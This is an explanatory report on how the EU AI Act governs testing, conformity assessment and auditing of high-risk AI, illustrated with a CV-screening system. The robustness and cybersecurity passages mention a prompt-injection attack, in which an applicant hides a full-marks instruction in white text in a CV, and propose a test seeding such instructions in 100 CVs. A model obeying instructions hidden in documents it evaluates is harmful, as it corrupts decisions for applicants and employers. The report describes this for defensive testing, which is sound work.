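# Testing and auditing the behaviour of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

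## What is a behavioural audit, and does the AI Act require one?

A behavioural audit of an AI system means running the system on chosen inputs and judging its outputs against stated criteria. The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024) does not define the term, and it does not impose a general duty to have an independent body audit how a system behaves. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires the company responsible to test the system, document the results, put it through a conformity assessment before sale and monitor it in use. The company often does all of this itself.

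The legislation uses the word "audit", but in narrower senses. Under Annex VII, notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some high-risk systems, periodically audit a company's quality management. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added Article 75a. This article allows the AI Office, a supervisory body within the European Commission, to appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it monitor the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. A recital of the amending regulation also refers to the audits that such platforms undergo under the Digital Services Act. An ordinary seller of hiring software could comply with the AI Act without any outsider having run its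 product.

### Three ways to audit a CV-screening system

Suppose a software company sells employers a system that reads CVs, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and lists the highest scorers first. An auditor could begin by reading the technical documentation that the Act requires the company to keep, which includes its test methods, metrics and results. A careful auditor can find serious faults there, such as that the company tested the system only on CVs in English but markets it across Europe. But an auditor who reads only the documents has to trust the reported figures.

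In an audit of management processes, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to learn how the company works, including who approves a new version, whether testers followed the written plan, and what happens when an employer complains about odd rankings. Such audits are familiar from quality certification in other industries, and they can expose a company that tests carelessly or ignores its own results. But a company with excellent procedures may still sell a system that marks down applicants with foreign degrees, because nobody there thought to test for this.

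In a behavioural audit, the auditor runs the system. They might take 300 CVs, make a copy of each that differs only in a two-year career break, and have the system score all 600. If they decided beforehand that a break should not change a score by more than five points, they can count the pairs that exceed the limit. The result is direct evidence about the product that does not depend on the company's own account. It applies only to the version, inputs and criterion the auditor chose, and it seldom explains why a score changed. To find the cause, the auditor usually has to go back to the documents and the staff.

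The same test can be more or less independent depending on who runs it. The company can run the career-break test on its own system, an employer can run it before buying, and an outsider can run it if given access. The Act requires the company to test its system, and brings in outside testers only in particular cases.

### The product-safety model

This arrangement comes from EU product law, which has governed toys, lifts and medical devices in a similar way for decades. Legislators write the requirements in general terms. For high-risk AI, the requirements are in Articles 8 to 15 and cover areas such as data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. European standards organisations then turn them into technical specifications, known as harmonised standards. Companies don't have to follow these standards. But once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal,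 a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the company meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

The next step is the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows before sale or first use that the product meets the requirements. A notified body takes part for some products, while for others the manufacturer carries out the assessment alone, which the Act calls internal control. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement and does not mean that an authority has inspected the product. Public authorities mostly get involved later, when they check products already on the market.

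In the hiring example, the software company is the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. No notified body is involved. The European Parliament and Council's list of codes for designating notified bodies covers AI in regulated products and three kinds of biometric system, but not recruitment, so the provider assesses its CV-screening system by internal control. The market surveillance authority has the strongest outside powers over the system. It is a national body that can check the system once it is on sale and order its correction or withdrawal. If the provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, the AI Office takes over that role.

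These roles can change. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has changed the system's intended purpose, and under Article 25 it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The original developer must then cooperate with the employer, and since the 2026 amendment this expressly includes giving targeted technical access for testing and validation. The developer does not have this duty if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

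The product model may not suit software of this kind. Two laboratories measuring the load at which a lift cable snaps should get nearly the same figure. But whether a ranking of job applicants is acceptable depends on the criterion and the test cases, and under internal control the provider chooses both, subject to the law and any standards it follows.

### Which systems are high-risk

All of these duties depend on whether a system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes to that classification. Both take into account the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider says it is meant for.

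The product route, in Article 6(1), applies to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the relevant product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route somewhat. AI used only for convenience, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also clarifies that a manufacturer whose AI is classed as high-risk can still rely on harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, where product law allows this and the standards applied also cover the AI requirements.

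The use route, in Article 6(2), depends on what people will use the system for. Annex III lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, only the uses the annex names are high-risk. These include recruitment, where the annex expressly mentions systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

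A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by leaving the final decision to a person. The draft gives the example of a ranking tool whose results recruiters may override. The tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. The European Commission also considers a system high-risk if the provider excludes high-risk uses in its terms of service but promotes them in its sales material.

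However, Article 6(3) exempts a system that falls within an Annex III use from high-risk status if it meets one of four conditions, all based on the idea that the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The table applies the conditions to hiring. The example for condition (b) adapts one in the Act's recitals, and the others come from the draft guidelines.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Hiring software that could qualify |
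|---|---|
| (a) Performs a narrow procedural task | A tool that checks a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
| (b) Improves the result of a completed human activity | A tool that tidies the wording of a recruiter's finished assessment without altering its conclusion |
| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | A tool that searches anonymised records of past hiring for bias or inconsistency |
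| (d) Performs a preparatory task | A tool that sorts applicants' degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight |

The European Commission's draft exempts software that only extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database. The Commission describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites point (d), the condition for preparatory tasks. If the software scores or ranks applicants, it is high-risk. A provider cannot avoid this by selling the filing and ranking modules as separate systems, because the Commission would assess modules that work together towards a hiring decision as one system.

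An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of the four conditions for exemption it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. A tool that predicts how well each applicant would do the job is therefore unlikely to be exempt. Even a tool for checking past hiring decisions loses its exemption if it evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them.

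Providers apply the exemption to themselves. Before sale, they must document why a condition for exemption applies and why the system does no profiling, and they must register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry, which no longer has to include a public summary of the provider's grounds for exemption. An authority can still demand the full assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But a provider that wrongly declares its system exempt also skips the testing duties, and the error may go unnoticed until an authority investigates.

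The guidelines are still a draft, so some of the examples above may change. They were due by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026), and the Commission published the draft on 19 May. It extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026 (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026). Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It will still matter in practice because market surveillance authorities are likely to start from it.

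### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons were that the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

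Systems already on the market get more generous treatment. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. If the software company begins selling its CV-screening system in 2026 and leaves the design alone, the high-risk duties may never reach it. (The draft guidelines still print the old cut-off, 2 August 2026. The amended article ties it to the new dates.)

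An older system loses its exemption once it undergoes a significant change, which Recital 177 of the Act equates in substance with a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Older systems never had that assessment, so there is no list of planned changes to compare an update with. Providers of hiring software may retrain or adjust their models often, and it is hard to say which update would end the exemption. The rule also gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and to be cautious about redesigning their systems afterwards, even when a redesign would improve them.

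The exemption is only temporary for systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed. A ranking tool made for public employment offices would therefore have to comply by that date, while a similar tool sold only to private firms might remain exempt. The large EU-wide IT systems listed in Annex X have until the end of 2030.

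The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, the list of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. An AI safety component in an industrial robot will instead fall under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's own, including those on quality management and monitoring after sale, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing sector rules already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and so where it can limit the Act's requirements.

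## What must a provider test before a high-risk system reaches the market?

A provider that puts a new CV-screening system on sale after 2 December 2027 must test it first. The main rule on testing is in Article 9, which requires a risk management system, a documented process for finding risks, reducing them and deciding whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current wording. The provider must continue this process for as long as the system exists, so it will usually repeat the steps below.

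### From risks to tests

The provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the system as intended. For example, the system might give low scores to qualified applicants whose CVs have an unusual layout. The provider then estimates how serious the risks are, both in intended use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For instance, an employer might tell recruiters to read only the top 20 applications when the tool is meant to help them choose the order in which to read them all. A provider that knows how busy recruiters are can foresee this misuse even if the instructions forbid it.

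Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It excludes, for example, the risk that an employer ignores a good shortlist and hires a friend, because no change to the software would reduce that risk.

The provider must then remove or reduce the risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate, such as a warning when the system fails to read part of a CV. It must also give employers the information they need and, where appropriate, training, taking into account what their staff are likely to know already. The provider must also consider whether the system may harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. For example, a tool that ranks applicants for apprenticeships may harm applicants under 18.

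The provider then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 requires this risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no scale and does not specify who decides. Article 16 places the duty on the provider.

Under paragraph 6, the provider tests to find the most suitable measures, so some tests must come before the measures. It must also test whether the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other technical requirements. Paragraph 8 lets the provider choose when to test during development but requires testing before sale or first use.

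The same paragraph requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is what the tester measures, and a threshold is the value it has to reach. The software company might require the system to shortlist at least 80% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified. (A later section covers how many applicants it needs to test to show this.) "Prior" means that the company sets the threshold before it sees the results. If it measures 74% and then lowers the threshold to 70%, it has not complied. The company does not have to file the threshold with anyone beforehand, so its own dated records will be the main evidence that the threshold came first.

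### What the other articles add

Articles 10 to 15 are more specific about what can go wrong. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate obligations, and four raters sorted them by type:

| Article | Obligations | Address an AI-specific risk | Prescribe a process | Prescribe a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
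| 10 Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 Logging | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

Schnitzer and colleagues used the text and the raters' notes to derive a list of 40 risk sources, such as inaccurate data labels and data poisoning. The list is useful for planning tests, but another team might produce a somewhat different one. All four raters worked at the same institution, and they agreed least on which obligations address an AI-specific risk. Their agreement on that category was 0.61, compared with 0.73 for documents, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

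The list is also only a minimum. It omits distribution shift, which occurs when a system receives data unlike the data its developers used. This could happen with hiring software whenever an employer in a new country or industry buys it. A provider that can foresee the problem must still address it under Article 9.

Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the intended purpose. If the company sells its system in Poland and Spain but takes nearly all its test CVs from Ireland, a high accuracy score is little evidence of how well the system works for Polish and Spanish applicants. The provider must also examine its data for bias, and Article 4a allows it to use sensitive personal data for this under strict conditions. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the Digital Omnibus that the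 quality rules cover test data even when the provider has not trained a model, for example because its system draws inferences about applicants from a knowledge base that experts wrote.

Article 13 requires the provider to report its test results in the instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's level of accuracy, the metric used to measure it, and the robustness and cybersecurity the employer can expect. Where appropriate, they must also state how the system performs for particular groups of people. The employer can then compare these figures with the system's performance on its own applicants.

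Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. A provider can easily check that a recruiter is able to move an applicant up the list, but it needs to watch some recruiters at work to find out whether they do so when the ranking is wrong. Article 14 does not explicitly require such trials, but Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system complies with Article 14, and a provider probably could not show this from the software alone.

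Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness includes coping with errors and inconsistencies, such as a badly scanned CV. Cybersecurity includes resisting attacks specific to AI, such as an instruction to award full marks that an applicant hides in a CV in white text. The Digital Omnibus made clear that a system can meet the cybersecurity requirement by fulfilling the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products.

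The article also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. Suppose the CV-screening system learns from which applicants do well at interview. Only applicants with high scores get interviews, so the system receives no evidence about good applicants whom it scored too low, and it may keep making the same mistake.

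### What the provider must record

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. On testing, they include:

- the test procedures and the main characteristics of the test data
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness, compliance with the other requirements and potentially discriminatory effects, with an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system
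- the test logs, and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons"

The signature lets an authority identify who took responsibility for a result. Read literally, the word "all" includes reports of tests that the system failed, so a provider whose system passed on its sixth attempt would have to keep the other five reports as well. The documentation is not public, but the provider must keep it available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

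Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include written procedures for tests before, during and after development, and to state how often staff must carry them out. An auditor can find problems without running the system by comparing these procedures with the signed test reports. For example, the procedures may require a robustness test for every new version, while the file for version 4 contains none.

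Manufacturers of regulated products often have similar duties already, and they can build the AI Act's risk and quality requirements into their existing procedures. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how to do this.

### What the law leaves to the provider

The Act does not specify the metric, the threshold or the acceptable level of remaining risk, and these choices can decide whether a system passes.

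Suppose the company tests its system on 1,000 applicants, of whom experienced recruiters consider 100 qualified. The system shortlists 100 people, and 70 of them are qualified. Its accuracy is 94%, because it classified 940 applicants correctly (70 shortlisted and 870 left out), but it missed 30% of the qualified applicants. It would pass a requirement of 90% accuracy but fail a requirement to find 80% of qualified applicants. Accuracy is a poor metric here because a system that shortlisted nobody would score 90%.

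There are good reasons for leaving these choices open. High-risk systems include exam-marking software, border-control tools and surgical robots, and no single error rate would suit them all. The requirements can also conflict. A simpler scoring method may be easier for recruiters to understand but less accurate, and a thorough check for discrimination may require more personal data about applicants. Article 9 calls for an "appropriate balance" between the requirements, and the provider usually knows the system best. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes criteria for adjusting requirements such as data governance and human oversight to how severe and uncertain the risks are. A fixed rule would make such adjustments harder and might impose costs that keep useful systems off the market.

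The main objection is that the provider has an interest in the result. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that each part of this definition has several possible interpretations. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks the interpretation that suits it.

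The probability of harm depends on whether the provider calculates it per application or per year of use. If a fault wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000, the probability per application is 0.1%. But if employers use the system on 20,000 applications a year, they can expect about 20 wrongful rejections, and at least one is practically certain. Testing less may also help a provider report a low probability. If it tests 100 CVs and finds no wrongful rejections, it might report a probability of zero, even though a test of that size has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a fault that affects one CV in 100.

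Severity is even harder to measure, because most harms to fundamental rights have no natural unit. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking them instead of giving them a price. How a provider combines severity with probability affects which problem it tackles first. Suppose one fault takes two points off the score of 5% of applicants, and the provider gives it a severity of 1. Another fault rejects 0.01% of applicants because they mention a disability, and the provider gives it a severity of 100. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.05 for the first fault and 0.01 for the second, so the lost points look five times worse than the discrimination. A provider that looked at severity first would start with the second fault. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies this approach, since it prohibits some practices however unlikely the harm is. They also recommend requiring probability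 estimates under several interpretations, which would make it harder to present only the most flattering one.

Thresholds should differ between uses, but that is not a reason to let providers set them, since a standard or an authority could also vary them by use. Under current law, a market surveillance authority can challenge the threshold for a CV-screening system as inappropriate, but it will usually first see that threshold when the system is already on sale.

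### Testing on real applicants

A provider can do much of its testing on old or invented CVs. Article 60 also allows it to test the system on real applicants before sale, under certain conditions. Article 2(8), as reproduced in the legislation database AGORA, generally exempts research and testing from the Act before a product reaches the market, but this exemption does not cover real-world testing.

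These rules already apply. *Article 61* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the related consent rules, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not these rules.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out the conditions. The software company must write a plan that covers the aims, methods, location, participants and duration of the test, and submit it to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, but only where national law provides for tacit approval. Elsewhere it has to wait for an authorisation. This is one of the few points at which an authority can see how a provider intends to test hiring software before the test takes place. The company must also register the test and agree with the employer on who is responsible for what.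 The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

Applicants must give informed consent before they take part. Under Article 61, the company must tell them that they can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason and without any disadvantage, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. It must date and document the consent and give them a copy. Applicants who withdraw can have their personal data deleted. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved. Qualified staff must supervise the test. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and fix the problem, or suspend or end the test. It is liable for any damage the test causes.

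Two of these conditions cause problems in hiring. The employer must be able to reverse and disregard the system's output, but it cannot easily reverse a rejection once someone else has the job. In a safer design, recruiters would decide on every application without seeing the system's scores, and their decisions would be compared with the scores afterwards. That would test the ranking, but not how recruiters respond to it. Requiring consent can also distort the results, because applicants who worry about how software will treat them may be the most likely to refuse. The test would then leave out some of the people who are most important to include.

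Article 60 originally covered only Annex III systems. The Digital Omnibus extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. It also added *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) for products in Section B, which include cars, aircraft and now machinery. Under this article, each member state can choose whether to allow real-world testing. A state that allows it must adopt a framework, notify the Commission and require a test plan agreed between the provider and the competent authority.

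These frameworks must include the Article 60 conditions on consent, supervision and time limits, but not the one on reversibility. This may be because nobody can undo a car's braking. The consent condition could cause difficulty on public roads, because the Act defines a test subject as someone who "participates" in the test, and it is unclear whether this includes a pedestrian who happens to cross in front of the car.

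### Simpler paperwork for smaller firms

The Act allows smaller firms to provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The Digital Omnibus extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff, to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 (both categories also have financial limits). The Commission must create the form, but the article sets no deadline. Firms that choose this option must use the Commission's form, and notified bodies must accept it. The form still has to cover every element of Annex IV, so a smaller firm has to run its tests and report the results like any other.

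Small and medium-sized enterprises can also simplify parts of their quality management system, as long as they have no partner or linked companies. Before the amendment, only microenterprises could do this. Small mid-caps cannot, but the Act requires their quality management to be proportionate to their size. These provisions do not lower the technical requirements for the AI system.

### The duties applied to CV screening

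The table gives one possible test and one record for each duty. The Act does not prescribe these tests or figures. The risk sources come from the list by Schnitzer and colleagues, which does not cover Articles 17 and 60.

| Article | Risk source | Example of a test | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | None named; the provider must identify the risks | Count how many qualified applicants an employer would miss by reading only the top 20 of 400 | Risk file with the threshold, the result and the reason for accepting the remaining risk |
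| 10 Data | Insufficiently representative data | Compare the test CVs with expected applicants by language, occupation and country of education | Description of the test data and its gaps |
| 13 Information for employers | Harmful model bias | Measure accuracy separately for applicants with academic and vocational qualifications | Instructions for use that state both figures |
| 14 Human oversight | Automation bias | Give recruiters 40 rankings, 10 with deliberate errors, and count the errors they correct | Signed report on the trial with recruiters |
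| 15 Accuracy | Insufficient accuracy | Check whether the system shortlists at least 80% of qualified applicants | Signed test report with the date on which the company set the threshold |
| 15 Robustness | Lack of robustness | Change the layout of 300 CVs but not the content, and count scores that move by more than five points | Test log with both scores for each CV |
| 15 Feedback loops | Self-reinforcing bias | Retrain a copy of the system on its own shortlists several times and compare the rankings | Report on each round of retraining |
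| 15 Cybersecurity | Adversarial input | Hide instructions to the system in 100 CVs and count the scores that rise | Test log and description of the fix |
| 17 Quality management | Not covered | Have a second tester repeat an earlier test from the written procedure | Test procedure and both signed reports |
| 60 Real-world testing (optional) | Not covered | Score real applicants for three months while recruiters decide without seeing the scores | Approved plan, consent forms and notice of the outcome to the authority |

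## Who checks the provider's tests, and when does an outsider run its own?

Once the software company has tested its CV-screening system, someone must decide in a conformity assessment whether the results show that the system complies with the Act. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) describes this process as a framework of technical and non-technical assessments covering Articles 9 to 15. Much of the work is reading the documentation and judging whether the recorded tests are good enough. For most Annex III systems, the company that ran the tests also makes that judgement.

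### Three questions that decide the route

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. On the amended wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets beside the old, the provider of a high-risk system can find its route by answering three questions:

1. Does a product law in Section A of Annex I cover the system? If so, the provider follows the procedure in that law, even if the system also falls within Annex III.
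2. If not, is it a biometric system under point 1 of Annex III? If it is not, the provider uses internal control, and no notified body takes part.
3. If it is biometric, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications? If so, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If not, it must use a notified body.

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

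The CV-screening company stops at the second question, as do providers of software for marking exams or assessing asylum claims. For biometric systems, the answer to the third question depends on the state of the standards, discussed in a later section. The first standard covers only quality management, so unless standards or common specifications for the technical requirements follow by December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need an outside assessment.

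The provider can normally choose its notified body, but a market surveillance authority takes that role if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the biometric system. In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security, an authority can also allow a high-risk system into use for a limited time before the provider has completed the assessment.

### Internal control

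Under Annex VI, the software company checks that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the CV-screening system meets the technical requirements, and checks that the development process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. The annex does not require new tests at this stage, or require the reviewer to be someone other than the tester.

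Suppose the system shortlisted 81% of qualified applicants in a test with a threshold of 80%. A careful reviewer would ask whether the sample was large enough to show that the true figure is above 80%. If a reviewer signed the declaration of conformity without checking this, no outsider would notice unless an authority later asked for the file.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, that Annex VI requires the company to assess its quality management only once. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of certifiers, but write in a personal capacity. They think a single inspection is inconclusive when a system keeps learning or its workings are opaque. An assessor also needs to know how the company deals with unexpected behaviour, and can only find out over time whether the company follows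 its own procedures.

### What a notified body can test

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes the procedure that involves a notified body. Suppose a company sells software that reads viewers' emotions from webcam video to show advertisers how people react to their commercials. Emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses in Annex III, and the company has not applied any standards.

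The company first submits its quality management procedures to a notified body, along with the technical documentation of every system they cover. It must declare that it has not filed the same application with another notified body. The notified body then decides whether the procedures meet Article 17 and gives its reasons.

The notified body then examines the emotion-recognition system's technical documentation. It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its task, remotely if appropriate. It might find that only 40 of the 2,000 people in the test data were over 65.

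Under point 4.4, the notified body can then demand more evidence or more tests, such as a test on 300 older viewers. The company might film these viewers in a well-lit studio, although its customers will use webcams in people's homes. If the notified body is not satisfied with the company's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". It might recruit its own viewers, film them at home and compare the system's output with what they report feeling.

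This is the Act's closest equivalent to a behavioural audit before sale, because an outsider chooses the inputs, runs the system and judges the outputs against the legal requirements. But the notified body has to run its own tests only if it is dissatisfied with the provider's, and Annex VII does not specify what should satisfy it. A notified body that accepts the provider's tests can issue a certificate without running the system.

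Point 4.5 covers access to the trained model, including its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A tester does not need these to run the system on chosen videos, but they may help to explain why it mistakes older people's neutral faces for sad ones. The notified body gets this access only if it submits a reasoned request, the access is necessary for the assessment, and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. Requiring other means to be tried first protects the company's secrets, but it prevents the notified body from starting with the model even when that would be the quickest way to find a fault.

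If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which may carry conditions. If it fails, the notified body must give detailed reasons. If the training data were the problem, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

After a system goes on sale, point 5 requires the notified body to carry out periodic audits of the company's quality management, but the annex sets no interval between them. For these audits, the notified body can enter the premises where the company designs and tests its systems. It may, but doesn't have to, run additional tests on the systems it has certified. It could, for example, repeat the test on older viewers with the latest version. The notified body gives the audit report to the company, and the annex doesn't require anyone to publish it.

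### AI in regulated products

A manufacturer of AI-based medical devices follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's technical requirements. Before the Digital Omnibus, Article 43(3) added only the parts of Annex VII on access to data, further tests, access to the model and retraining. The amended article also adds the assessment of quality management (point 3) and the periodic audits (point 5).

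The European Parliament and Council call the change to quality management a "technical correction", but it fills a gap that Jacobs and colleagues had identified. They compared the assessment procedures available under each product law in Section A with Annex VII. Annex VII closely resembles Module H1, a procedure in which a notified body examines both a product's design and the manufacturer's quality system. Among the product laws they mapped, only those on lifts and cableways offer Module H1.

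Other laws often allow a notified body to examine one specimen of the product, after which the manufacturer makes sure that the rest match it. This works for identical copies of a toy, but is less suitable for AI whose behaviour changes after sale, for example because its own outputs influence the data it learns from. Jacobs and colleagues argue that procedures designed to find faults in physical production may miss such changes.

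They also warned that the Commission's Omnibus proposal would create the opposite problem. The proposal added an assessment of quality management but deleted the provisions on data access and tests, so under some product laws a notified body could have approved the manufacturer's organisation without examining the AI. The final text requires both the quality management assessment and an examination of the AI.

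However, the new article leaves it unclear whether notified bodies can run additional tests after sale. Point 5 allows these tests only on systems with a certificate under Annex VII, and Article 43(3) does not carry over the provision under which notified bodies issue that certificate. A notified body could argue that the sector's own certificate counts instead, but the text does not settle this.

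#### When a manufacturer can avoid a notified body

Some manufacturers may apply harmonised standards instead of having a notified body assess their product. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements. For example, a toy manufacturer could not use this option if the available standards and specifications covered accuracy and robustness but not human oversight.

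This raised a question about which products are high-risk. Read strictly, the third-party assessment condition in Article 6(1) excludes a toy whose manufacturer can avoid such an assessment by applying standards. Jacobs and colleagues reject that reading because the condition on AI standards in Article 43(3) would then never apply. The Omnibus supports their view, since its recitals imply that a product can be high-risk even if its manufacturer has this option. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission's draft guidelines also interpret the Article 6(1) condition broadly, so more products count as high-risk than businesses may have expected.

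The Omnibus also settled that the provider of a system covered by both a product law and Annex III follows the product law's procedure. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, for example, is listed in Annex III and may also be a medical device. The product procedure may involve a notified body where Annex III alone would not. But the rule could also reduce outside scrutiny, because a biometric system inside a product that the manufacturer may assess alone might no longer need a notified body.

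#### Risks that product law overlooks

Even a good procedure does not help if product law keeps the AI out of the high-risk category. Legislators wrote most of these laws without AI in mind, and classified products by the dangers they pose without it. Jacobs and colleagues argue that adding AI can make a product much more dangerous without moving it into a category that requires a third-party assessment. Neither the technical requirements nor the outside check then applies to the AI.

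Jacobs and colleagues' main example is custom-made medical devices. Medical device law exempts most of these from third-party assessment, apart from implants in the highest risk class. Custom-made software that informs a diagnosis can therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even if a mistake could kill the patient. They call for urgent correction, but the Omnibus did not change this rule. The gap may be small at present, because a custom-made device must be made to a written prescription for a single patient, and few AI systems are likely to fit that description. The gap could grow if personalised medicine makes such software common.

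The European Parliament and Council say the AI Act complements product law by addressing risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. This is true for products that count as high-risk, but the objection about products that product law leaves out remains unanswered.

### When the AI Office is responsible

The new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for assessing, before sale, high-risk systems that it supervises and that need a third-party assessment. Few systems qualify, and they are mainly biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Regulated products built on the provider's own general-purpose model remain with national authorities, and Annex III systems outside biometrics do not need a third party. A CV-screening system built on the provider's own model would come under the AI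 Office's supervision, but the provider would still assess it alone.

The provider applies to the Commission, which must delegate the tests to a notified body acting on its behalf, so the AI Office will not run them itself. The provider pays the notified body directly, as under an ordinary contract. But the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the notified body does it badly, and the provider appears to lose its free choice of assessor. Both differences give the notified body less reason to please the provider.

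### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This applies even if only the existing customer will use the changed system. An employer that makes such a modification becomes the provider and must carry out the assessment.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The table shows how the rules might apply to CV screening.

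| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The system keeps learning from interview results, within limits described in the first assessment | No, because the provider planned the change |
| The provider corrects a spelling mistake on the recruiter's screen | No, because neither compliance nor the intended purpose is affected |
| The provider replaces the underlying language model, which it had not planned to do | Probably, because accuracy and robustness may change |
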